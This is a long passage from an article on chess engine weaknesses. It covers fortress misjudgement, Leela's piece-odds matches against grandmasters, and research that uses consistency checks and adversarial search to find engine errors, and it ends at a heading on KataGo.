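Programmers have long known how to recognise some fortresses directly. The Chessprogramming wiki describes blockage detection, in which the program checks whether a chain of locked pawns shuts out the stronger side's king. If it does, the program treats a draw as the best that side can achieve and stops searching for a win. This works well for endings with only kings and pawns, but other pieces can jump over or break up the chain, and checking for every exception takes time.

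Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes tests made up of many games between versions of the engine. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, one reader says that fortress detection has not added enough playing strength in these tests to justify the extra code. Fortresses are rare, and a detector slows the engine in all the positions without one.

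This is good evidence that the weakness does little harm against another copy of Stockfish, but much weaker evidence about other opponents. Both copies misjudge fortresses in the same way, so the losing side evaluates a drawn fortress as lost and its search doesn't favour reaching one. An opponent that recognises fortresses would reach them more often.

An engine that forces play to avoid a fifty-move draw can lose, as Rybka did against Nakamura. In the forum thread *Idea for recognizing fortress/encouraging progress*, one programmer says a milder approach worked well in the engine Joker, which gave a larger bonus for pawn moves after 50 plies without progress. Joker tried reversible moves first and pushed pawns only if those failed.

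Joseph Ellis addressed the problem directly with Crystal, a version of Stockfish that detects fortresses and discards fewer lines early. Crystal shows that programmers can reduce the weakness if they are willing to give up something else, and Zahavy and colleagues measured how much it can be reduced.

### Fifty-three hard positions

In 2021, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested whether neural networks, which learn from games instead of rules, had learned about fortresses without a detector. He collected fortresses, added or removed pieces, and gave the resulting positions to several of Leela's networks. According to Zahavy and colleagues' summary of his study, even the best network did not solve all of them after a million simulations (a simulation is one pass of the search down to a new position).

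Steingrimsson found that Leela sometimes hardly examined the right move because its network gave that move a low probability. Making it examine several of its top moves helped. In other cases it chose the right move but still misjudged the position. He suggested that a group of differently trained programs might do better.

DeepMind's team tried this with AlphaZero. They trained ten players within one network, using a label in the input to indicate which one was playing. They rewarded nine for winning and for placing their pieces differently from the other players, and trained the remaining one, player 0, only to win. The ten players together played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

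The positions the team gave the players included two sets. The Penrose set contains 53 fortresses, locked positions and variations on them, and a program gets a point if its evaluation after searching is close enough to the true result. The Challenge set contains 15 puzzles in which the program must find every move of the solution. The short search was a million simulations for AlphaZero and two minutes for the other engines. The long search was 100 million simulations for AlphaZero and 20 minutes for the others.

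| Percentage solved | Penrose, short | Penrose, long | Challenge, short | Challenge, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30 | 32 | 35 | 47 |
| Stockfish 15 | 42 | 57 | 47 | 51 |
| Crystal | 54 | 58 | 52 | 53 |
| Single AlphaZero | 41 | 45 | 29 | 30 |
| Player 0 | 41 | 50 | 16 | 42 |
| Ten players, one answer chosen | 42 | 50 | 18 | 42 |
| At least one of the ten correct | 43 | 55 | 40 | 53 |

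A hundred times as much search raised the single AlphaZero's result on the Penrose set by only four percentage points, and the group's by eight. With ten times as much thinking time, Stockfish 8 gained just two points, while Stockfish 15 gained 14 and almost caught Crystal, whose fortress code mattered most when time was short.

The evidence that a varied group helps with fortresses is weak. With 53 positions, the difference between 45% and 50% is two or three positions, and DeepMind trained only one full-sized version of each system. Choosing an answer from all ten players did no better on the Penrose set than using player 0 alone. The last row is higher, but it counts a position as solved if any of the ten players was right, and nobody could tell which one was right without knowing the solution.

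According to the published answers, 46 of the 53 positions in the Penrose set are draws. A program that answered "draw" every time, without searching, would score 87%, far more than any engine in the table. The set therefore measures how much weight engines give to extra material, and its scores don't distinguish a program that recognizes fortresses from one that tends to call positions drawn.

### Missing from the training games

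DeepMind also investigated why AlphaZero did so badly, using a smaller version that solved under 4% of the Penrose set with a million simulations. The full-sized version solved 41% with the same amount of search. It had learned from four times as many positions per training step, taken from a wider range of games. So a larger training run helped much more than a larger search.

Changing the training games helped most, however. When half of the small version's training games began from the test positions, it solved 96% of the Penrose set, though it was not given the answers and had to learn them by playing. The team then began some games with the fifty-move count already well advanced, so that the draw came sooner, and the version solved all 53. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that these positions are not inherently beyond a computer, and that AlphaZero gets them wrong because they almost never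 arise when it plays itself.

But what AlphaZero learned did not carry over to a new kind of fortress. When DeepMind trained it on 36 of the positions, chosen at random, it solved 88% of the other 17, most of which were variations on the training positions. In a harder test, DeepMind held back Penrose's 2017 position and all its variations. AlphaZero solved only 2 of these 17 positions (12%), although 15 were draws. Nearly all of the 36 positions it trained on were also draws, but it had not learned from them that extra material can be useless.

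This version also did not fit Business Standard's description of engines that defend perfectly while evaluating their position as lost. In Penrose's position, its network gave the drawing and losing moves about the same probability. It evaluated White as winning before it searched and as losing afterward.

### Leela's fortress against Stockfish

A fortress also kept Stockfish from winning a game in a major computer tournament. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe game 189 of the rapid event at the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, in which Leela had a lost position against Stockfish but escaped defeat by building a fortress. Leela was using a 190-million-parameter transformer that Monroe and Chalmers had trained. It was an early form of the design to which Monroe and colleagues attribute more than 100 rating points.

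At the critical moment, only one move drew, a king move to g7. Monroe and Chalmers later gave the position to a slightly larger network, with 243 million parameters, without any search. It gave the king move a probability of 92.8% and these chances for the result:

| Result for Leela | Probability |
|---|---|
| win | 2.2% |
| draw | 76.3% |
| loss | 21.5% |

After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish scored the same position at +7 in its own favour. A score of +3 normally means a more than 99% chance of winning. Stockfish's score then stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw.

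Stockfish went wrong before the fortress was complete, while it was still winning. It needed to choose lines that kept Leela from closing the position, but its scores didn't favor those lines. Leela's network could distinguish a drawn fortress from a lost position, so its search could favor moves that led to a fortress.

An engine that misjudges blocked pieces can lose the game, not just miss a win. In a game from the 21st championship, Leela pushed a pawn to b4, trapping Stockfish's rook on b3. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its evaluation turned against it only several moves later, and Leela won. To check that Leela's network chose the push because of the trap, Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2, which let the rook escape. The probability the network gave the push fell from 37% to under 5%.

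These two games were chosen to show the networks at their best, so they can't show how often Leela outplays Stockfish in this way. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* reports that Leela did no better than Stockfish on a constructed locked position in which White's extra rooks were useless. Both reports could easily be right, because Leela learns from its own games, where a losing side often survives by closing the position but boards full of useless pieces hardly ever occur.

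### Correction history

According to Stockfish's announcement of version 18, changes to the search, including one called correction history, help the engine detect stalemates and evaluate fortresses significantly better than before.

Correction history lets the engine learn during a search that its network is wrong about a certain type of position. When the search of a position returns a different score from the network's, the engine stores part of the difference in a table, under a feature such as the arrangement of the pawns. It then adjusts the network's score for other positions with the same feature:

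corrected score = network's score + stored correction

Suppose the network gives +3 to every position with a particular set of locked pawns, and that each new result moves the stored correction a quarter of the way towards the latest difference. (Stockfish's actual rules are more complicated.) If the search keeps finding that such positions are draws, the corrected score falls like this:

| Draws found so far | Stored correction | Corrected score |
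|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +3.00 |
| 1 | −0.75 | +2.25 |
| 2 | −1.31 | +1.69 |
| 3 | −1.73 | +1.27 |
| 4 | −2.05 | +0.95 |

This method suits fortresses because their pawns rarely move, so thousands of positions share one entry in the table. A draw found in one of them lowers the scores of all the others, and the engine starts choosing lines that keep the pawns flexible. The method also works without a definition of a fortress, so the engine doesn't need a separate detector.

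But the search has to find some draws first. If every line ends with a bishop on the board and a score of +3, the search result matches the network's evaluation and there is nothing to correct. Correction history should therefore help most when the search can already reach stalemates, repetitions or the fifty-move limit in some lines, and least when the fortress has only just formed. It can also wrongly lower the score of a winning position that has the same pawns.

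The announcement includes no figures for fortresses, and the release's overall rating gain also reflects a new network and many other changes. Stockfish 15's 57% on the Penrose set provides a baseline for testing version 18, but a fair test would also need ordinary winning positions, to check that the engine had not just become more likely to evaluate any position as a draw.

### What the weakness is worth

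How much an opponent gains from a misjudged fortress depends on which side the engine is playing:

| Situation | Correct result for the engine | Result after the error |
|---|---|---|
| It lets a losing opponent build a fortress | win | draw |
| It is already defending a fortress | draw | usually still a draw |
| It could build a fortress but chooses another defence | draw | loss |
| It attacks a fortress and avoids the draw with a bad move | draw | loss |

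The first case is the most familiar, and Leela's escape is an example. If chess is a draw with perfect play, this case does not make an engine more exploitable, because the best possible opponent would score at least half a point without first getting into a lost position.

The last two cases do make an engine more exploitable, because it loses a position it could have held. Nakamura's win over Rybka is an example of the last. The third has received less attention. An engine already in a fortress usually has an easy choice, but building one often means giving up more material. In one Challenge position White must sacrifice a rook, and in another White gives up a bishop and then closes the board with a series of pawn checks. An engine that scores the finished fortress at −5 will choose a defence it scores at −3, even if that defence loses. Stockfish 15 failed on nearly half of the Challenge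 set after 20 minutes a move, though not all of those puzzles involve fortresses.

To profit from this, an opponent must first outplay the engine until only a fortress can save it. Another engine can do that, but a human almost never can. Humans therefore have to rely mostly on the first case, which earns them a draw, and they must still lock the position without first losing to a short tactic.

Zahavy and colleagues mention that Nakamura drew with Mittens, a recent Chess.com bot, using tactics similar to those he had used against Rybka. In 2018, Andrew Tang drew three one-minute games against an early Leela network by the fifty-move rule. These results show that the method can still work, but neither player faced a top engine at full strength in a slow game.

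Even occasional fortresses would noticeably raise a human's score against an engine. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* puts Stockfish's rating at 3700 and Magnus Carlsen's peak at 2882. At that gap, the Elo formula gives Carlsen about one point from 100 games, most likely from two draws, although the two ratings come from different pools of players. A specialist who could lock the board and draw one game in ten, without winning any, would score five points from 100, the expected score at a rating gap of about 510 instead of 818.

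## Leela's matches at piece odds, 2024 to 2026

At piece odds, the engine starts without one of its pieces. The human has a winning position before the first move and only has to avoid mistakes, so any weakness people can exploit should show up in the score.

The score in odds games measures how often real players can turn a winning position into a win. It doesn't measure exploitability, however. With perfect play, the side with an extra knight should win every game, so the value of the game is already 1 for the human, and no opponent can score higher.

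Volunteers have run odds versions of Leela on Lichess since late 2023, and by December 2025 these bots had played more than a million games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that he runs them on his home computers, writes their opening book and tunes their settings. Most of the reported results come from him, an organiser, but anyone can look up the games.

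In this table, 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds a move:

| Date | Human | Leela starts without | Time limit | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | mostly 3+2 | 7 of 10 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | mostly 3+2 | 4½ of 14 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 4½ of 8 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | ½ of 9 |
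| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | 2 of 16 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 4½ of 14 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90+30 | 9 of 31 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen (Xiong without a knight) | 3+1 | 20 of 34 |

### From Navara's win to Liang's defeat

Grandmasters used to beat engines at knight odds. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four such matches against Komodo between 2020 and 2022, all played at 15+10 and all won by the human.

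David Navara, the top Czech player, played Leela at piece odds on 30 March 2024. According to *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024), he had played through more than 250 of Leela's odds games by hand and set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock. He won both games at 5+3, then shortened the time limit to give Leela a better chance. He scored 4½ points from six games at 3+2, but only half a point from two games at 3+1.

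Leela used an ordinary network in that match, with a contempt setting to make it play for complications. Such networks were trained on games that start with all the pieces, and they played poorly at larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that with a bishop missing, the network seemed to play as if the bishop were still there and neglected squares that needed guarding.

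The developers therefore trained networks for odds games. They started from an existing strong network and generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games in which a Leela network, a piece down, played a network trained to imitate humans. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, explains in Kaufman's thread that the two networks never swap colours. The new network learns to play a piece down with one colour and to predict human moves with the other, so it can search for moves that people are likely to answer badly.

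The improvement was large. In an unofficial knight-odds match at 15+10 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, the new network won 14 games, drew two and lost two (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). In December 2024 it faced Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). In the ten games at 3+2, he drew four and lost six.

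Navara scored 75% at 3+2 against the old version and Liang 20% against the new one. That is a difference of more than 400 points by the Elo formula. The samples are tiny and Navara had prepared unusually thoroughly, but luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### Why a worse move can score better

An ordinary engine chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. This is a poor guide in a lost position, because every move loses against best play. It can also lead the engine to score fewer points after the human has lost the advantage.

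Suppose Leela can force a draw by exchanging queens. Keeping them on the board loses if the human finds one difficult reply and wins otherwise. The human finds such replies 30% of the time.

| Leela's move | Score against a perfect opponent | Average score against this human |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange queens | ½ | ½ |
| Keep the queens | 0 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

Leela should exchange queens against a perfect opponent, but keep them against this human or anyone else who misses the correct reply more than half the time.

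However, a longer search makes the imagined opponent stronger. Monte Carlo tree search first visits the opponent's replies roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network gives them, then shifts towards whichever works best. After 10,000 visits, nearly all of them go to the difficult reply, and the score for keeping the queens drops towards 0, so Leela exchanges them.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, proposed a way around this. The search works as usual in positions where Leela is to move. When the opponent is to move, it works as usual only up to a fixed number of visits, then picks replies at random in proportion to the visits each has received so far. Those proportions stay fixed, however badly the replies turn out.

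If the limit is 50 visits and the difficult reply has received 15 of them, that reply keeps getting 30% of visits for the rest of the search, and the score for keeping the queens stays near 0.7. Leela's own moves still benefit from the whole search, so in effect Leela plans as a strong player facing a weaker one.

Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search contempt |
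|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, examining 20,000 positions instead of 800 made the results worse. The developers already knew this and had deliberately limited the search. With search contempt, more computing power improved the results again. The bots began using the method in late February 2025, and Joshi estimates that it raised their rating against humans online by about 150 points.

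Search contempt can choose a losing move, as in one of Joshi's examples from a game with all the pieces. White had a level position, and ordinary search would have moved a rook to d1. Search contempt, with a limit of five visits, pushed a pawn to d6 instead. The network evaluated the resulting position as level, but it was lost for White, at −0.82 on a scale from −1 to +1.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a blog post on Lichess, explains the trade-off with rock-paper-scissors. A player who always chooses paper beats an opponent who favours rock, but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. Similarly, an engine that gambles on human mistakes can score better against people but becomes easier for a perfect opponent to exploit. The refinements to search contempt are meant to limit the damage. Mcgowan describes a version that spends part of its search on ordinary analysis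 to prevent most blunders.

### Leading players with an extra piece

In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue, played Leela in the first knight-odds match at a slow time limit. He had an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela searched 20,000 positions a move, which took about a second.

*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's account of the result. Benjamin won the first two games, lost one and drew five, winning the match 4½–3½. After the first day the organisers raised the limit to 30,000 positions, and Leela outscored him over the remaining five games. Kaufman thought this could be a coincidence, and it easily could, since only one of those five games was decisive. Leela drew the last game from a losing endgame.

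Players much stronger than Benjamin did far worse in blitz. Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8½–½ at 3+2 a day after Benjamin's match. Nakamura lost 14–2 in May, which was better than the average result for elite players. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that other top-50 players had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version and won none.

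Nakamura, who had once beaten engines by giving up his own rooks, meant to play only three games. He won the first and lost the next two, then decided to continue until he won again, but he never did. Kaufman thinks Nakamura resigned some games too early because he was interested only in a second win, and that 13–3 might have been a fairer score, though still a heavy defeat.

According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura won two games at rook odds, drew five and lost seven, even though he had the first move in eight of the 14. A rook should have been a much bigger advantage, and he had expected it to be. Leela was running on a newer graphics card by then, but Kaufman thought this made only a modest difference.

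### Jerusalem and the 97% figure

Online blitz has two obvious problems as evidence: the humans have little time, and nobody can be sure that they play without help. An event at a Jerusalem chess club on 29 November 2025 avoided both. The players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, sat together in one place and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results at rook odds:

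| Opponents | Games | Leela won | Drawn | Humans won | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Titled players | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |

The players were rated from 1900 to 2463. Most were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings, so Leela may have performed somewhat better than these figures suggest. It also played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card and moved at blitz speed throughout.

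The organisers checked the humans' moves with Lichess's accuracy score, which compares them with Stockfish's. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move lowers a player's estimated chance of winning, so a player who starts a rook ahead and stays ahead will almost automatically score high. The losers' scores are more informative than the winners', because they show how few errors it took to lose a game begun with an extra rook.

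### A queen for a knight

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it started without its queen and the human without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% at 3+0 in the first 300 or so games against strong players, so Kaufman added one second a move.

Even then, International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games before anyone won the prize. Xiong, whose blitz rating was over 2700, had a losing score on his first day but finished with 20–14. He said he had learned a lot from one-minute games against the version that starts without its queen. The International Master Felix Xie had the next best result, 25–32. The grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell finished well below an even score.

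The programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz results prove nothing, because people overlook simple things at that speed. Replying in *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. But he said titled players would rarely play long games for a small prize, and that cheating in them would be harder to detect. He also thought some of Leela's wins came from many small errors by the human instead of one blunder.

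A second challenge began on 21 March 2026. Leela now played without either knight at 3+0, and the prize would go to the first player with a winning overall score that included at least ten wins. Kaufman expected that winning the prize would again take a player of roughly Xiong's strength. The organisers do not seem to have published a result.

### Leela closes the board

Levy, Kasparov and Nakamura kept positions closed because engines played such positions badly, and Leela now uses the same strategy against humans. Kaufman observed that in the queen-for-knight games it often aimed for a closed position, in which the human could not see how to win without giving back material. As with Rybka's rooks in 2008, the extra material is worth little without open lines. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and it is hard to stay accurate for that long with three minutes plus one second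 a move.

In a blitz game from March 2024 that Sadler gives, Leela declined to win back material so that it could keep its opponent's pieces shut in. It had started without a knight against a player rated 2354. On move 19 it could have restored the material balance by taking a knight on e5 with a pawn, but this would have given Black's pieces some freedom. Leela castled instead, Black's knight retreated, and Leela advanced its pawns on the kingside.

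By move 28 one black rook was trapped on e3, the other had to defend a pawn, and a knight on f8 had no useful moves. Black gave up the trapped rook for a knight and resigned nine moves later.

The best human answer is to exchange pieces. At the start, a player with an extra knight has seven pieces against six, not counting kings and pawns. After five exchanges it is two against one, and Leela has much less left to create problems with. Navara made this one of his rules, and the winners in Jerusalem also simplified to winning endgames. Kramnik had exchanged queens against Fritz in 2002 for the related reason that it left him fewer tactics to miss.

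Leela will accept a worse position to avoid such exchanges, for instance by retreating a knight that the opponent has offered to trade. But Sadler points out that it often exchanges an opponent's active piece so that only the passive ones remain. Its positions are also not always closed. In Jerusalem it won mostly through tactical complications that a master could have solved with enough time.

Closed positions can also suit the human, depending on which side can still make progress once the pawns have locked. In the last game of his match, Navara blocked every pawn advance that might have opened the board, exchanged the right pieces and won without giving Leela any counterplay.

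These results largely leave untested the engines' old weakness in judging fortresses, which a human can exploit when behind in material and trying to hold a draw. At piece odds the human is ahead and wants to open the position, so a method like Nakamura's against Rybka would give up the advantage.

### Repetitions, extra time and repeated openings

Humans found that they could reliably draw by repetition. Leela is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela's expected score falls below the half point a draw is worth, so it often allows the repetition. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge found such draws fairly easy to get, but the draws did little to help them win the prize.

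Leela's position is objectively losing, so it would be right to take the draw against a perfect opponent, but doing so against a weak one gives up points because Leela would probably win if it played on. Leela Chess Zero gives this as the reason Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem was higher against titled players, who tended to refuse the repetition. Rybka made the opposite error against Nakamura in 2008, when it avoided a draw that it should have accepted.

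Extra time helped humans much more. In early 2024 the ordinary network with contempt had already won 178 games and drawn two at 1+1, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, while players rated above 2600 could compete with it in longer games. For rook odds, Leela Chess Zero compares the Jerusalem games with blitz against top-50 grandmasters:

| Time limit | Average opponent | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Performance rating |
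|---|---|---|---|
| 3+2 | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| 90+30 | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

The gap is almost 600 points. This is only a rough estimate because the two groups of opponents were so different, but a large gap is to be expected, since only the human gets more time to think in slower games. The organisers limit how many positions Leela searches, so it moves in a second or two at any time limit. The slow games therefore don't show how well Leela would play if it also used an hour to think.

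The result most like an old-fashioned anti-computer win came from a player who sought out a sharp opening. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, by the Lichess blogger ArnieChipmunk, explains that the knight-odds version of Leela follows ordinary opening theory. This works well for Leela in closed openings, where the missing knight matters less, but is risky when the position opens quickly.

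He chose the Philidor Countergambit, an eighteenth-century opening with a terrible reputation, because he had studied it and thought that Leela's missing knight might give him counter-attacking chances. To his surprise, Leela entered the most tactical line, and he sacrificed a rook as Morphy had suggested in the 1850s. He won after a few failed attempts, and even a rook ending with three extra passed pawns took him dozens of moves. Other players took even longer to win. Kaufman recalls that the grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before he won one.

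## Automated searches for engine errors, and the comparison with Go

A person looking for an engine's weaknesses can try only a few lines at a time, but a computer can try far more. Researchers have used computers to check chess engines on hundreds of thousands of positions and to play millions of games against copies of Go programs.

### Exploitability of a fixed engine

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, treat an engine that always plays the same move in the same position as an enormous table mapping positions to moves. If perfect play is a draw, as the correspondence results suggest, the best opponent wins every game when some line beats this table, and the engine's exploitability is ½. If no line does, it is 0. (If the line works only with White, the average over both colours is ¼.) Exploitability therefore can't shrink gradually as the engine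 improves, and is still ½ after programmers repair 999 of 1,000 losing lines.

Cui and colleagues give a small example from noughts and crosses. The second player follows fixed rules: win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then a side. This strategy draws against an opponent who starts in the centre. But it loses if the opponent starts in a corner and, after the second player takes the centre, adds the opposite corner. Following the rules, the second player then takes a third corner, and the opponent blocks by taking the last one, which creates two threats at once. This weakness would never show up in games against opponents who start in the centre, however many were played.

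Real engines often vary their moves, for instance because they run on several processors at once. A prepared line then works only if the engine makes the expected move every time. If it does so with probability p at each of n moves, and the game is a draw whenever it deviates, then

exploitability = ½ × pⁿ

For a line of 20 engine moves, this gives:

| Chance of each expected move | Chance of the whole line | Exploitability |
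|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The engine in the last row does not necessarily play better chess than the one in the first, but it is harder to predict. This is why Shannon proposed random choices between nearly equal moves. The true figures could be higher, since an opponent might have other winning lines ready for when the engine deviates.

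The computation needed to find a losing line can rise steadily, unlike exploitability itself. Against an engine with fixed replies, a search only has to branch at the opponent's moves, but with 35 legal moves each time, 20 moves still give about 8 × 10^30 lines. Cui and colleagues found exact measurement infeasible even for short chess puzzles, so they tried a few strong replies at each turn and followed the one that the player handled worst. This method can expose a weakness but can't rule one out. They also applied it to people and language models, and treated the engine's own moves as correct.

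### Checking an engine against itself

It is much cheaper to look for single positions that an engine must have scored wrongly. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this by comparing positions that should have the same value. If an engine scores them differently, at least one score is wrong, and nobody needs to know the right answer. They used four checks:

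- **Forced move:** when a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the result.
- **Recommended move:** the score should stay almost the same after the engine plays the move it considers best.
- **Swapped colours:** White gets Black's position and Black gets White's, with the other side to move.
- **Turned board:** without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

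For the first three checks, they took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. For the last, they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces and no pawns. Leela scored each position on its scale from −1 to +1 after searching 400 positions. The table gives the share of cases in which its two scores differed by more than a given amount:

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
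|---|---|---|---|
| Turned board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, occurring in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one, from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

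A search of 400 positions is very short. In the odds match against Benjamin, Leela searched 20,000 in about a second. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search:

| Positions searched | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

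Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 positions, cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The decline was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If it continued to a million positions searched, Leela would still fail by more than 0.25 in one or two positions per million. This projection is only rough because it assumes a search about 300 times larger than any tested.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find the worst errors. Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm instead. It keeps the positions whose scores change most when the board is turned, then combines and alters them to make new ones. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, random sampling found score differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of cases, while the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%, depending on the run. The failure rate in ordinary positions therefore understates what a search aimed at errors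 could find.

Stockfish 15.1 failed all four checks too. Fluri and colleagues tested it with its neural network and with its older hand-written evaluation. To match Leela's strength, it had to search 81,000 positions with the network and 4.1 million without it. Differences above 0.25 occurred in 2.8% to 5.1% of cases with the network and 1.2% to 1.7% without it. These rates are much higher than Leela's, but Stockfish reports a certain win once its advantage is large enough, which inflates the differences.

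The version with the weaker evaluation was thus more consistent. When the researchers cut its search to 81,000 positions, it became about as inconsistent as the network version or worse. They took this as slight evidence that the amount of search affects consistency more than the quality of the evaluation does.

However, consistency checks catch only errors that depend on how the position is oriented on the board, so they miss errors that the engine makes every time. An engine that scores a drawn fortress at +5, for example, will probably give its mirror image the same score and pass.

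### Repeating the tests on Stockfish

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier test of Stockfish 15 that had reported many inconsistencies. They got almost the same results with the original positions and a 10-ply search. Swapping the colours changed about 10% of the scores by more than a pawn unit, even though larger differences were allowed in lopsided positions.

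But many of the original positions were random placements, checkmate problems or endgames. Martin and colleagues also took 21,000 positions from real games on Lichess and searched them to 20 plies. Differences of more than 0.3 pawn units almost disappeared in these positions. The deeper search alone did not remove the failures, since colour-swap failures on the original positions became more common at 20 plies.

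They also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, the engine's score at 20 plies gave one side an advantage of 0.66 in the original and 2.17 in the mirrored version, but the two scores agreed from 25 plies on. The scores eventually agreed for every position in the sample, although a deeper search could in principle have separated them again.

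Most of the differences at 10 plies came from the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order. Plain alpha-beta search returns the same score in any order, but Stockfish searches moves that come late in the list less deeply. Martin and colleagues altered the program so that it listed matching moves in the same order on both boards. At 10 plies, this change removed 95% of the differences in random positions and about two-thirds in the Lichess positions. At 20 plies, the change removed only 5% to 10% of the differences completely, but reduced about half to under 0.4 pawn units.

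They concluded that the inconsistencies are a feature of the search and not a bug, because a permanent fix would slow Stockfish down without making it stronger. That is a good reason for its programmers to leave the code alone, but an attacker looks for the rare positions where the search fails. In 0.4% of the Lichess positions, a 20-ply search found a forced checkmate on one board and missed it on the other. Edwards's bishop move against Lobanov, which engines rejected for days, shows that a shortcut in the search can occasionally hide a strong move.

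*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the latest successor to this work, tests language models instead of engines. The researchers asked six models to score 500 pairs of pawnless positions, each pair consisting of a position and its 180-degree rotation. Even the most consistent model gave scores within three pawn units of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The researchers used Stockfish as the reference and discarded pairs whose two Stockfish scores differed too much, so the study provides no new evidence about engines.

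### From a wrong score to a won game

An attacker who finds an inconsistent score still needs several more things:

1. The wrong score has to make the engine choose a different move.
2. That move has to turn a draw into a loss.
3. The engine has to make the same mistake with its full thinking time.
4. The attacker has to reach the position from the start of the game, although the engine chooses half the moves.
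5. The attacker then has to win against an engine that may play perfectly from that point on.

Leela's rook move meets the first condition and perhaps the second, but only with a search of 400 positions. The random pawnless positions almost certainly fail the fourth.

Playing normally and waiting for a failure wouldn't help either, so the attacker has to steer the game towards one. If Leela makes 60 moves in a game and 0.03% of its positions have a large recommended-move failure, about one game in 55 contains such a failure. With 3,200 positions searched, fewer than one game in 160 does, and most of those failures probably don't change the result.

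A computer can learn to do that by playing against a frozen copy of the engine. Stockfish and Leela are open source, so anyone can get a copy. The method that Timbers and colleagues developed for measuring exploitability works this way, although *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that its tree search takes a lot of computation. The attacker also needs to win some games during training, because if it loses every game, the results don't show which of its moves were better. One remedy is to start against the engine's network with almost no search, then increase the engine's search as the attacker improves.

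### How trained opponents beat KataGo

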